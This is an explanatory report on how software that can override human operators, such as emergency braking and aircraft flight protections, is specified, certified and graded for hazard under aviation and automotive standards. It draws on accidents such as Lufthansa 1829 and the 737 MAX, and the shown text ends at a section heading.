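# Specifying, verifying and certifying software that can override a human operator

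## What override software is and which standards govern it

Override software is software that can refuse, limit or replace a human operator's command. Automatic emergency braking in a car, for example, uses a camera or radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. It can do this even when the driver is pressing the accelerator because she means to steer round the obstacle at the last moment. Airliners, trains and power stations also have override software, under industry names such as envelope protection, train protection and interlocks.

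Override software exists because operators make mistakes, and some mistakes leave no time for a warning to work. But the software can also be wrong, and then it acts against a capable operator. Developers therefore have to decide in advance when the software should override the operator, then persuade someone else, often a public authority, that their decision is sound and that the code implements it.

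### Limiting, adding and taking over

Some override software only limits a command. On an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner in normal operation, a pilot who holds the sidestick hard over can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees at most, because the flight computers between the stick and the control surfaces cap the bank angle. This is a hard limit, which the pilot cannot exceed by applying more force. Boeing chose a soft limit for the 777, on which the control wheel becomes heavy beyond about 35 degrees of bank but the pilot can still turn it further by applying more force. Blocking a command completely is the extreme case of limiting it, as when a gearbox controller does not engage reverse if the driver selects it at motorway speed.

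Other override software adds a command that the operator never gave. Emergency braking and electronic stability control both do this. Stability control brakes a single wheel to turn a skidding car back towards the direction the driver is steering. The driver still operates the other controls.

The software can also take over entirely for a time. A ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 predicts the aircraft's path. If that path meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. A train-protection system comes close to taking over when it cuts traction and holds the emergency brake on until the train has stopped. These types of override can overlap, as when a car brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator, which both refuses one command and adds another.

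Legal responsibility does not match these divisions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, lists emergency braking among the functions for which the driver remains fully responsible. This holds even during the second or two when the software is braking.

### Wrongful and missed intervention

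An override can fail by acting when it should not (a wrongful intervention) or by not acting when it should (a missed intervention). An example of a wrongful intervention is a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a clear motorway, leaving the lorry behind no room to avoid it. Delseny and colleagues call the two failures false positives and false negatives, and report that reducing both is already a strong concern in driver assistance, even though a responsible driver is at the wheel.

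Reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 25 metres. Swerving takes less room, because moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car covers 18 metres. Between 25 and 18 metres from the obstacle, the radar readings are the same whether the driver is about to steer around it or is looking at her phone. Software that brakes at 25 metres prevents every collision in this simple model, but it also brakes when the driver was about to swerve. If it waits until 18 metres to avoid this, the driver looking at her phone hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

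The trade-off becomes less strict as the software gets better information. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze, for example, would partly separate the two groups and could reduce both kinds of failure at once. A milder action, such as light braking, also eases the trade-off because it does less harm when the software is wrong to intervene, although it also helps less when intervention is needed.

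Which failure matters more depends on what happens after the software intervenes. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, one in which it can remain without danger, so railway engineers can let their systems brake on slight evidence, with delays as the main drawback. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and a car that stops abruptly in fast traffic may be exposed to a new danger.

### Verification and validation

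Suppose an emergency braking system brakes when it shouldn't because its radar mistakes overhead signs and bridges for stationary cars. To prevent this, its engineers require the software to ignore stationary objects when the car is travelling above 80 km/h. A programmer implements the requirement exactly, and tests confirm that the software ignores stationary objects at 81 km/h and responds to them at 79 km/h. If the car then approaches a broken-down lorry in its lane at 110 km/h, the software will not brake, because it correctly implements the requirement.

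Verification checks that the software does what its specification requires, and this software passes. Validation checks that the specification is right for the real situation. This specification is not, and validation would have revealed the error if someone had considered the lorry.

The standards define validation differently. In ARP4754B, the aviation standard for developing aircraft systems, it means establishing that the requirements are correct and complete, which is the sense used above. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has a narrower definition, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, in which validating a safety system means demonstrating that it meets its safety requirements specification. The braking software is also valid by that definition if its specification includes the rule about stationary objects. The chapter explains that such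 definitions suit a generic product going into a particular system. The supplier verifies that the product performs a task, and the customer validates that it does so under the conditions of the customer's own machine. Such definitions leave no term for software that meets its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover.

Cases that the specification doesn't cover are a large part of the problem for override software, because an override acts in the rare, untidy situations that a specification is most likely to omit. A specification can also contradict itself. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* credits the software engineer Michael Jackson with the observation that different specialists write different parts of the requirements, and the parts conflict without anyone noticing. For example, if one engineer writes the rule about stationary objects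 and another writes that the car shall brake for any vehicle in its lane, no program can satisfy both.

### Standards, regulations and certificates

A regulation is law, and a manufacturer that breaks it may be barred from selling the product or face penalties. A standard is a document that sets out how a committee of engineers has agreed something should be done. Following it is voluntary unless a regulation, an authority or a contract requires it. A certificate is a statement by an authority or an assessor that a particular design, product or organisation meets stated requirements.

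Aviation ties the three together closely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (AC 20-115D, 2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. The circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant who chooses its method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The few applicants who try another method must show equivalent software safety and obtain the agency's approval. Both authorities issue certificates for the aircraft, the engine or a piece of equipment, not for software alone.

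The link is looser for cars. Delseny and colleagues, writing from Europe, explain that a new vehicle model must conform to national and international rules before it goes on the market, but manufacturers adopt standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily, at least for the commercial advantage. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal rules. Regulations cover some override functions, including emergency braking, and can tightly restrict where a function may operate. The first United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in June 2020, limited the function to 60 km/h and to roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

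In general industry, "certified" often means only that a private assessor, such as one of the German TÜV organisations, has given an expert opinion on a component. Suppliers frequently submit components for this assessment, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by a technology consultancy, notes that people sometimes call it safety certification. The assessment does not give permission to operate the plant where the component is installed.

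### The main standards and how they fit together

| Standard | What it governs | Edition in force |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Development of civil aircraft and their systems | December 2023 |
| ARP4761A | Methods of safety assessment for those systems | December 2023 |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | December 2011 |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Second edition, December 2018 |
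| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction | First edition, June 2022 |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry generally | Second edition, 2010 |

Each of the main aviation standards builds on the results of the one before. For software that limits an airliner's bank angle, engineers use the methods in ARP4761A to work out what would happen if the limit came in too early, too late or never, and how severe each outcome would be. They then follow ARP4754B to turn those findings into requirements, first for the aircraft, then for its systems and finally for individual items of hardware and software. Each item also receives an integrity level, from A for the most critical to E for the least, which determines how rigorously its developers must work. The software team receives the requirements and the level, and DO-178C sets out the objectives the team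 must meet and the evidence it must produce. The limit itself, such as 67 degrees, is chosen in the earlier stages, so a team can follow DO-178C faithfully and still deliver software with the wrong limit.

DO-178C is the oldest of the aviation documents in force. RTCA, the American body that publishes it, works jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which issues the same text as ED-12C. FAA (2025) listed no revision of DO-178C among the documents RTCA had in work. The committees are instead adding to the material around it. The June list in FAA (2026) includes a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software and a new edition of the FAA's circular, AC 20-115E. *WG-117*, the web page of the responsible EUROCAE working group, gives target dates of June 2029 for a revised document on software tools and June 2030 for one on model-based development.

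Road vehicles have two standards, where aviation has a chain of them, and which one applies depends on whether the hazard comes from a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that makes the braking system stop a car on an empty road. The system that ignored the broken-down lorry had not malfunctioned. According to the scope that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives for the draft of the next edition, ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover a function that is dangerous even when it performs as designed.

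Delseny and colleagues recount that engineers recognised this gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, and a separate group then wrote what became ISO 21448. That standard addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards from an inadequate specification, such as the rule about stationary objects, and from inadequate performance, such as a camera that low sun can blind. Its method sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know of them. The aim is to shrink the unsafe share, including scenarios nobody has yet discovered, while keeping the function reasonably available. Without the availability condition, a braking system could avoid all wrongful interventions by never acting.

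The trial version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was aimed particularly at emergency intervention systems, such as emergency braking. The current edition (2022) is not intended for existing functions with well-established and trusted methods of verification and validation, such as stability control and airbags. Stability control also overrides drivers, but it is exempt because of its long record.

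The third edition of ISO 26262 has not yet been published. ISO lists the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, for a twelve-week ballot from 14 October 2026, and the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, also shows Part 2 as a draft. According to ISO (2026), at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft, and a final draft must then pass a second vote on the same terms. The ballot on Part 8 runs into January 2027, so the 2018 edition will stay in force into at least that year. The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage, and ISO recorded it as a working draft in July 2026.

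Many of the standards that govern override software derive from IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission designed it both as a base for sector-specific standards and as the standard to apply where a sector has none (IEC, 2010). ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries all grew out of it. Nuclear plants have IEC 61513, of which IEC (2026) lists a new third edition, and European railways have their own set of standards. Aviation's DO-178 has a separate origin, since its first version came out more than a decade before IEC 61508. Reflecting these different origins, the standards use different grading scales, and no official table converts one into another. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest, whereas the strictest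 level in DO-178C is A.

Voting on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new text explicitly includes human factors in its scope, which should interest anyone building an override. However, it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

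## Deciding whether the operator keeps an off switch

A team that lets its software override the operator also has to decide whether the operator can override the software. The answer determines how good the intervention rules have to be. If a driver can cancel an emergency stop by pressing the accelerator, an error in the rules may only jolt her, but if she cannot, the car brakes to a standstill regardless of what is behind it.

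### The options

A full off switch lets the operator disable the software altogether, as the autopilot disconnect button on an airliner's control wheel does. It protects against every kind of wrongful intervention, including ones the designers didn't foresee, but operators can also use it to disable a system that is right. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch described such a case from March 2015, when the crew of a steam-hauled charter train near Wootton Bassett opened a valve to cancel an automatic brake application. The open valve also made later brake demands ineffective. The train then passed a red signal and stopped on a junction that an express had crossed less than a minute earlier.

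A soft limit leaves the final decision to the operator. On the 777, for example, the control wheel becomes harder to move as the aircraft leaves its normal range, so pilots are unlikely to push through the limit absent-mindedly, though they may still do so in panic or disorientation. A hard limit stops them from doing so. It also lets pilots move the controls to their full travel without judging where the limit lies, which helps when they have two seconds to avoid a hillside. However, they cannot override a hard limit that the software applies at the wrong moment.

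The last option is to give the people on board no means of stopping the software, which suits vehicles whose occupants are not operators. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed to let manufacturers build driverless cars without a brake pedal. One reason, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that a passenger could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system.

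A designer can combine these options. The Boeing 777 has soft limits and a guarded switch that disconnects its primary flight computers so the pilots can fly without the limits.

### Whether the system has a safe state

The first test is whether the software can put the system into a safe state, because that determines how much harm a wrongful intervention does if nobody can stop it. In a simple model, the operator tries to stop an intervention and is right to do so with probability q. A wrongful intervention that continues does harm W, and stopping a needed intervention does harm M. The expected harm is qW without an off switch and (1 − q)M with one, so the off switch reduces expected harm if q is greater than M/(M + W).

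For a train, W is usually a delay, while M may be a collision. If the collision is a thousand times worse than the delay, the driver would have to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time to justify an off switch. For an aircraft close to the ground, either error can cause a crash, so M and W are about equal and the pilot only has to be right more than half the time. The model leaves out operators who press the switch by accident or too late to matter, and both weaken the case for having one.

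IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems in nuclear power stations, which US regulations incorporate, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. Only a deliberate action by the operator may then return the safety system to normal. The standard still allows designers to provide for deliberate operator intervention while the action is under way. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it is safe only while it is being cooled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's condition and throttled back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

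Road vehicles are harder to place because stopping a lorry is safe in an empty yard but not in a motorway lane. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report in an American truckers' magazine, describes an investigation into Freightliner trucks that the regulator opened in 2023 after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. In some incidents the truck stopped completely in its lane. W was then far more than a delay, and it depended on the traffic behind, which a forward-facing radar does not measure.

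### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

Airbus and Boeing, the two large makers of airliners, both have to design without a safe state, but Airbus chose hard limits and Boeing chose soft ones. They disagree about q, the chance that a pilot who wants to go beyond the limit is right.

Defenders of hard limits can point to US Airways flight 1549, the Airbus A320 that lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese in January 2009. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the protections let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risk of a stall as he landed on the Hudson River. It also found that a software function that damps slow pitch oscillations had weakened his nose-up commands in the last seconds. The designers had not written that function with a water landing in mind.

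Defenders of soft limits sometimes cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet above the Pacific in February 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, which permanently bent the wings, and landed in San Francisco. An Airbus in normal operation limits the crew to 2.5 times the force of gravity, so they would need considerably more height to recover. The usual reply is that an Airbus would not have let the crew roll the aircraft over. That is true as long as the protections are working, and limits on bank angle are well suited to catching an upset that begins, as this one did, with a failed engine and an inattentive crew.

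Neither flight settles the matter, and accident rates do not either, since Airbus and Boeing fleets also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

The weakness of a hard limit became apparent on 5 November 2014, on an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. Three small vanes on the aircraft measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle reaches a threshold. The threshold falls as the aircraft's speed approaches the speed of sound.

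According to the German investigators, two of the three vanes froze in similar positions during the climb. The computers compare the three readings and discard the odd one out, so they discarded the reading from the working vane. As the aircraft climbed, its Mach number rose, which lowered the threshold for stall protection until it met the frozen readings. The stall protection activated at about 31,000 feet, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick back, and then had to hold it about halfway back to stay level.

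The cockpit had no control for turning the protection off. After consulting the airline's engineers on the ground, the crew cut off part of the air data the protection relied on. The flight computers reverted to a mode called alternate law, which lacks that protection, and the flight continued to Munich. In an emergency directive that December, EASA warned that in the worst case even pulling the sidestick fully back could not stop the nose from dropping. It told crews who saw the symptoms to switch off two of the three air data units.

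Airbus had provided those switches so that crews could isolate a faulty sensor. They served as an off switch for the protection only because someone worked out the connection and had time to do so. An aircraft descending at 4,000 feet per minute takes almost eight minutes to reach sea level from 31,000 feet, but 45 seconds from 3,000 feet. Crews who encounter faulty angle-of-attack data soon after take-off therefore have far less time to improvise. This happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, when the faulty data triggered a function called MCAS.

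The pilots of flight 1829 also had evidence that the software lacked. They could see the horizon and compare their speed and attitude with a normal climb, so they were almost certainly right. A hard limit applies regardless of such evidence. Better sensors would make such cases rarer, but the voting logic was designed to handle one bad vane and failed when two froze together.

### What the rules require

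American rules for large airliners deal with disengagement in two places. The first, 14 CFR 25.1329, covers the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Each pilot must have controls that quickly disengage both, within reach while flying by hand. The autopilot must also not create a potential hazard if the pilots push against it while it is engaged.

The second rule, 14 CFR 25.672, covers stability augmentation and other automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the flying-quality requirements. If such a system fails, pilots must be able to make an initial correction without exceptional skill or strength. The designer may let them do this either by deactivating the system or by moving the flight controls in the normal direction, so the rule does not require an off switch. It applies only to failures, so it does not give pilots the right to exceed a bank limit that is working as designed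 in a situation the designers did not foresee. The authorities had to write extra requirements, called special conditions, for the Airbus designs that have such limits.

NASA's *SWE-134*, a requirement for the agency's safety-critical and mission-critical software, specifies how an operator override must work but not whether there should be one. The operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function, so that it doesn't happen by accident. The guidance suggests two separate buttons or a touchscreen entry followed by a physical button.

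The number of actions required to override an automatic system should depend on how much time the operator has and how easily they can undo a mistake. NASA's two actions suit a flight controller on the ground who is about to cancel a spacecraft's automatic shutdown, since the controller may have minutes and a slip of the hand could be disastrous. A single press on the control wheel suits an airline pilot whose autopilot is diving at the runway, because the pilot has only seconds to act and can re-engage an autopilot disconnected by mistake.

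Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general right to an off switch. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement presupposes a safe state in which to halt, which an aircraft in flight does not have.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not directly bind aircraft or car manufacturers, because the Act leaves those products to separate EU laws on aviation and vehicle approval. However, the European Commission has to take the article into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws. The Act also applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that executes rules defined solely by people, which describes most of the flight protections now in service.

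### The American ban on switching off emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the US regulator NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles and prohibits manufacturers from installing a control whose only purpose is to turn it off.

The ban does not apply in certain law enforcement cases. A control with another purpose may also disable the braking as a side effect, for example when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive. The software may also reduce its own function or shut down when it detects a malfunction, provided it warns the driver. In most cases the braking must come back on when the driver next starts the car.

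The ban on sole-purpose controls does not by itself rule out a design in which pressing the accelerator pedal hard ends the braking, because the pedal has another purpose. In such a car, the driver can switch off the braking during an emergency but can no longer disable the system before setting off.

Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to allow a manual control, and the agency summarized their objections in its reply (Federal Register, 2024). They listed situations where emergency braking is inappropriate or dangerous, such as driving on a racetrack, around off-road obstacles or in a parade, or following a cycling race closely in a support car. Some road structures also trigger false alarms. A roof-mounted kayak that overhangs the windscreen might make the car brake without registering as a malfunction, so the automatic shutdown would not help.

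NHTSA rejected the request. It considered the exception for other vehicle systems broad enough to cover many of these cases, and saw no reason to exempt road cars just because some owners race them. It said that a well-designed system will detect equipment such as the kayak and deactivate itself. This is the least convincing part of the reply, because a driver wants an off switch mainly for when the software has not detected its own error. Lufthansa flight 1829 showed that software can act on false data without registering a fault.

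In Europe, UN Regulation 152 lets a manufacturer provide an off switch for emergency braking if deactivation takes at least two deliberate actions and the braking comes back on at the next start. The driver must also be able to interrupt an emergency stop by a positive action, such as flooring the accelerator. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data on over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars built to this regulation. Drivers switched the braking off more than ten times in 0.2 per cent of the cars, or about 60, and on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips, or about 600. The petitioners concluded that a switch would hardly reduce the benefit of emergency braking.

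NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones, and that nobody had shown that the European data applied in the United States. Even if Americans switched the braking off a hundred times as often, it would stay on for 99.5 per cent of trips, so the difference would have to be very large to overturn the conclusion. A better objection is that the figures count uses of the switch and do not record what happened next. The 600 trips may have been mostly in parades and on racetracks, where the switch is meant to be used, or they may have been drunken drives home, where turning off the braking does harm.

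The standard is in force, but manufacturers do not yet have to comply with it, and its future is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade body, challenged it in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. The new administration froze pending regulations three days later, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the amendments it had published the previous November. The court suspended the case in February 2025 at the government's request, and it was still suspended in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

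On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, does not mention lifting the ban on off switches. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although some press reports treated the extension as settled. In a statement included in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to all road users.

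The proposal does reopen the factual question behind the ban. In 2024, NHTSA dismissed as speculative the manufacturers' argument that a related requirement, to avoid all contact in tests, would cause more wrongful braking. It is now asking the public for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. If wrongful interventions prove common, a driver who cancels one is more likely to be right, so q rises and the case for a switch strengthens.

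### A pilot who means to crash

So far this report has assumed that the operator wants to avoid an accident. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The hard limits on bank, pitch and speed made no difference, because the autopilot descended at a normal rate and never came near them.

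The cockpit door also had an override. Cabin crew could unlock it with an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious, but someone in the cockpit could block this with a switch. The designers gave the person inside the final decision because they expected the attacker to be outside. Within days, EASA recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times.

On 30 September 2026 both pilots were in the cockpit of flydubai flight FZ1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 carrying 174 passengers from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The attorney general of the United Arab Emirates said the co-pilot had attacked the captain with the cockpit's crash axe and tried to take control (Khaleej Times, *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues*, 2026). Payne and Plucinska (2026) reported for Reuters in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai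 attack* that the injured captain opened the door and passengers overpowered the co-pilot. Flydubai credited off-duty crew with securing the aircraft, which landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Pavithran (2026) reported in *flydubai incident* that UAE investigators allege a plot to target Ben Gurion Airport. These allegations were still under investigation in early October.

Reuters reported that the aircraft lost 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, while Khaleej Times cited tracking data showing a loss of more than 14,000 feet in slightly less time. The 737 has no hard limit on pitch. An Airbus in normal operation limits the nose to 15 degrees below the horizon. At a cruising speed of 230 metres per second, that corresponds to a loss of roughly 6,000 feet in 30 seconds. A hard limit could therefore have given the captain and the passengers more time, but it would not have stopped a co-pilot left alone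 at the controls.

Stopping a pilot who intends to crash requires software that can take over the flight path and prevent the pilot from taking it back. Existing systems that take over let the pilot regain control. A pilot can cancel a recovery by the F-16's ground-collision system or a landing by Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. More than 2,000 aircraft now carry Autoland, according to an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint. An off switch barely reduces the effectiveness of these systems because the pilots they rescue are unconscious, disoriented or distracted and do not resist, whereas a pilot who intends to crash would use the switch at once.

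In 2006 Boeing patented a system that no one in the cockpit could switch off. If it detected a security breach, it would cut off everyone in the cockpit from the controls and hand the aircraft to a qualified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Nobody has put it into service. Mint gives the main objection, which is that an attacker could break into a link or program that can override a rogue pilot, and a software fault could trigger it. Every aircraft with the system would carry these risks, including those with trustworthy crews.

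A lockout would also have to withstand a determined pilot with time to experiment, so designers would have to put circuit breakers and sensor switches out of reach. But the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 used such switches to regain normal control. The system would also need to recognise a crime from the flight path and the pilot's commands, and flight 1549, an A320 gliding towards the Hudson River with a city on both sides, would have looked much like one. A human controller on the ground might judge better, but flight 1549 was on the water three and a half minutes after the bird strike.

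Airline executives told Payne and Plucinska that it was hard to guard against a rogue pilot. A lockout could crash the aircraft by itself, unlike the measures airlines already use, such as a second person in the cockpit. It would also be on every flight, while very few flights have a rogue pilot, so even a low rate of false activation could kill more people than the lockout saved.

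## Classifying the hazard and setting the tolerable failure rate

Before they write code, the designers of any override must decide how bad each failure would be and how often it can be allowed to happen. The designers of a pilot lockout, for example, would need to know how often it could activate wrongly before it did more harm than good. Aviation and the car industry both have standard procedures for these decisions, and in both the answer depends heavily on what the designers expect the operator to do once the software has gone wrong.

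### The aviation procedure

Engineers begin by listing failure conditions, which describe what goes wrong for the aircraft, whichever part caused it. For software that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall, the list would include pushing when there is no stall, not pushing when there is one, pushing too far, and pushing again each time the pilot corrects. They consider each one in every phase of flight, since a false push at 35,000 feet leaves the pilots far more time to recover than one just after take-off.

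They then grade each condition by its effect on the aircraft, the occupants and the crew. The grade determines how often the condition may occur under 14 CFR 25.1309, the American system safety rule for large airliners. It usually also determines the DO-178C level of any software that could cause the condition. The effects and rates in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on complying with the rule.

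| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | 10⁻³ | D |
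| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The limits are approximate, and for the two most severe grades the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

The rule itself states the requirement in words rather than the circular's numbers. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that it is not expected to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. This can be stricter than the numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a manufacturer builds 10,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 600 million hours. A condition that occurs at exactly the limit then has a 45 per cent chance of happening at least once.

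The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that airliners suffered a severe accident about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. That gave a limit of one accident in ten million hours for all of Concorde's systems together. Checking the total proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. An aircraft with more such conditions could exceed the overall limit even if each condition met its own.

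In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This requirement often matters more to designers than the tolerable failure rate. Even if a sensor fails only once in ten billion hours, the manufacturer can't design the aircraft so that this failure alone could cause a crash. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen.

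The probability limits do not cover programming errors. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks from service records, but a programming error is present from the first flight and has the same effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The circular therefore applies its numbers only to causes that are "statistically controllable". For complex software it relies on development assurance, meaning planned and documented work that becomes more rigorous as the severity rises. Level A software has gone through the most demanding process in DO-178C, but the level does not measure how often the software fails.

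Wrongful and missed interventions by the same software can receive very different grades. A false nose-down push near the ground is dangerous by itself, whereas a missed push does harm only if the aircraft is also about to stall. Under the circular, engineers can therefore multiply the probability of a missed push by that of an approaching stall. If a type of aircraft came close to a stall once in 100,000 hours and the protection failed to act on one such occasion in 10,000, the two would coincide once in a billion hours. Multiplying is allowed only if the two events are independent, and ice can make them dependent by bringing an aircraft close to a stall and also freezing the vanes that should detect it.

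### The 2024 system safety rule

The FAA rewrote 25.1309 in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The American rule gained a separate hazardous grade, and the ban on catastrophic single failures moved into it from the guidance. European rules had contained both since 2003, and the delay had drawn criticism. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened after two crashes, objected in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance" from the 1980s.

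The largest change concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, an override might have a monitor that compares two sensors and blocks the software if they disagree. If the monitor fails silently, the aircraft flies normally until a sensor also fails, and then nothing stops a false command. Manufacturers must now eliminate latent failures where practical and otherwise keep the time they go undetected as short as possible.

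Stricter conditions apply where one hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic. The manufacturer must first show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000, and the further failures that would then be catastrophic must not occur more often than about 10⁻⁵ per hour in total. Multiplying those limits gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the permitted 10⁻⁹, so at least one of them has to be tighter. For example, if a monitor is not working one-thousandth of the time, the sensor may fail only once in a million hours.

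The rule applies to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs, so it doesn't force changes to airliners already in service. Under the accompanying circular, they should also document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, but a failure can still be given a lower grade because the pilots are expected to deal with it.

### Credit for the crew's response

Many failures would crash an aircraft if the pilots did nothing. The FAA lets engineers count on the pilots to respond if the aircraft shows the crew what is wrong, the crew recognises it, and it is reasonable to expect them to act correctly in time. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, and manufacturers should not use it in place of a sound design.

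The circular also states that estimating the probability of crew error is not currently feasible. If specialists judge that the pilots will recognise the failure and will not be overloaded, the engineers may treat the pilots' correction as successful. They can count it only as certain or absent, so they cannot give it a 95% chance of success.

Assuming that the pilots will respond to a failure can change its classification. Suppose a false nose-down push is catastrophic if the pilots don't respond and major if they do. Counting on them to respond raises the allowed failure rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 10,000. It also lowers the required software level from A to C and permits a design in which a single failed sensor can cause the push.

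### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on such a judgement for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The aircraft had an override called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements for tight turns at high speed.

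Pilots could interrupt MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel that also move the stabiliser, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. They could stop it from moving the stabiliser at all by using two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because a description had been dropped from the draft of their operating manual.

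#### How Boeing graded the hazard

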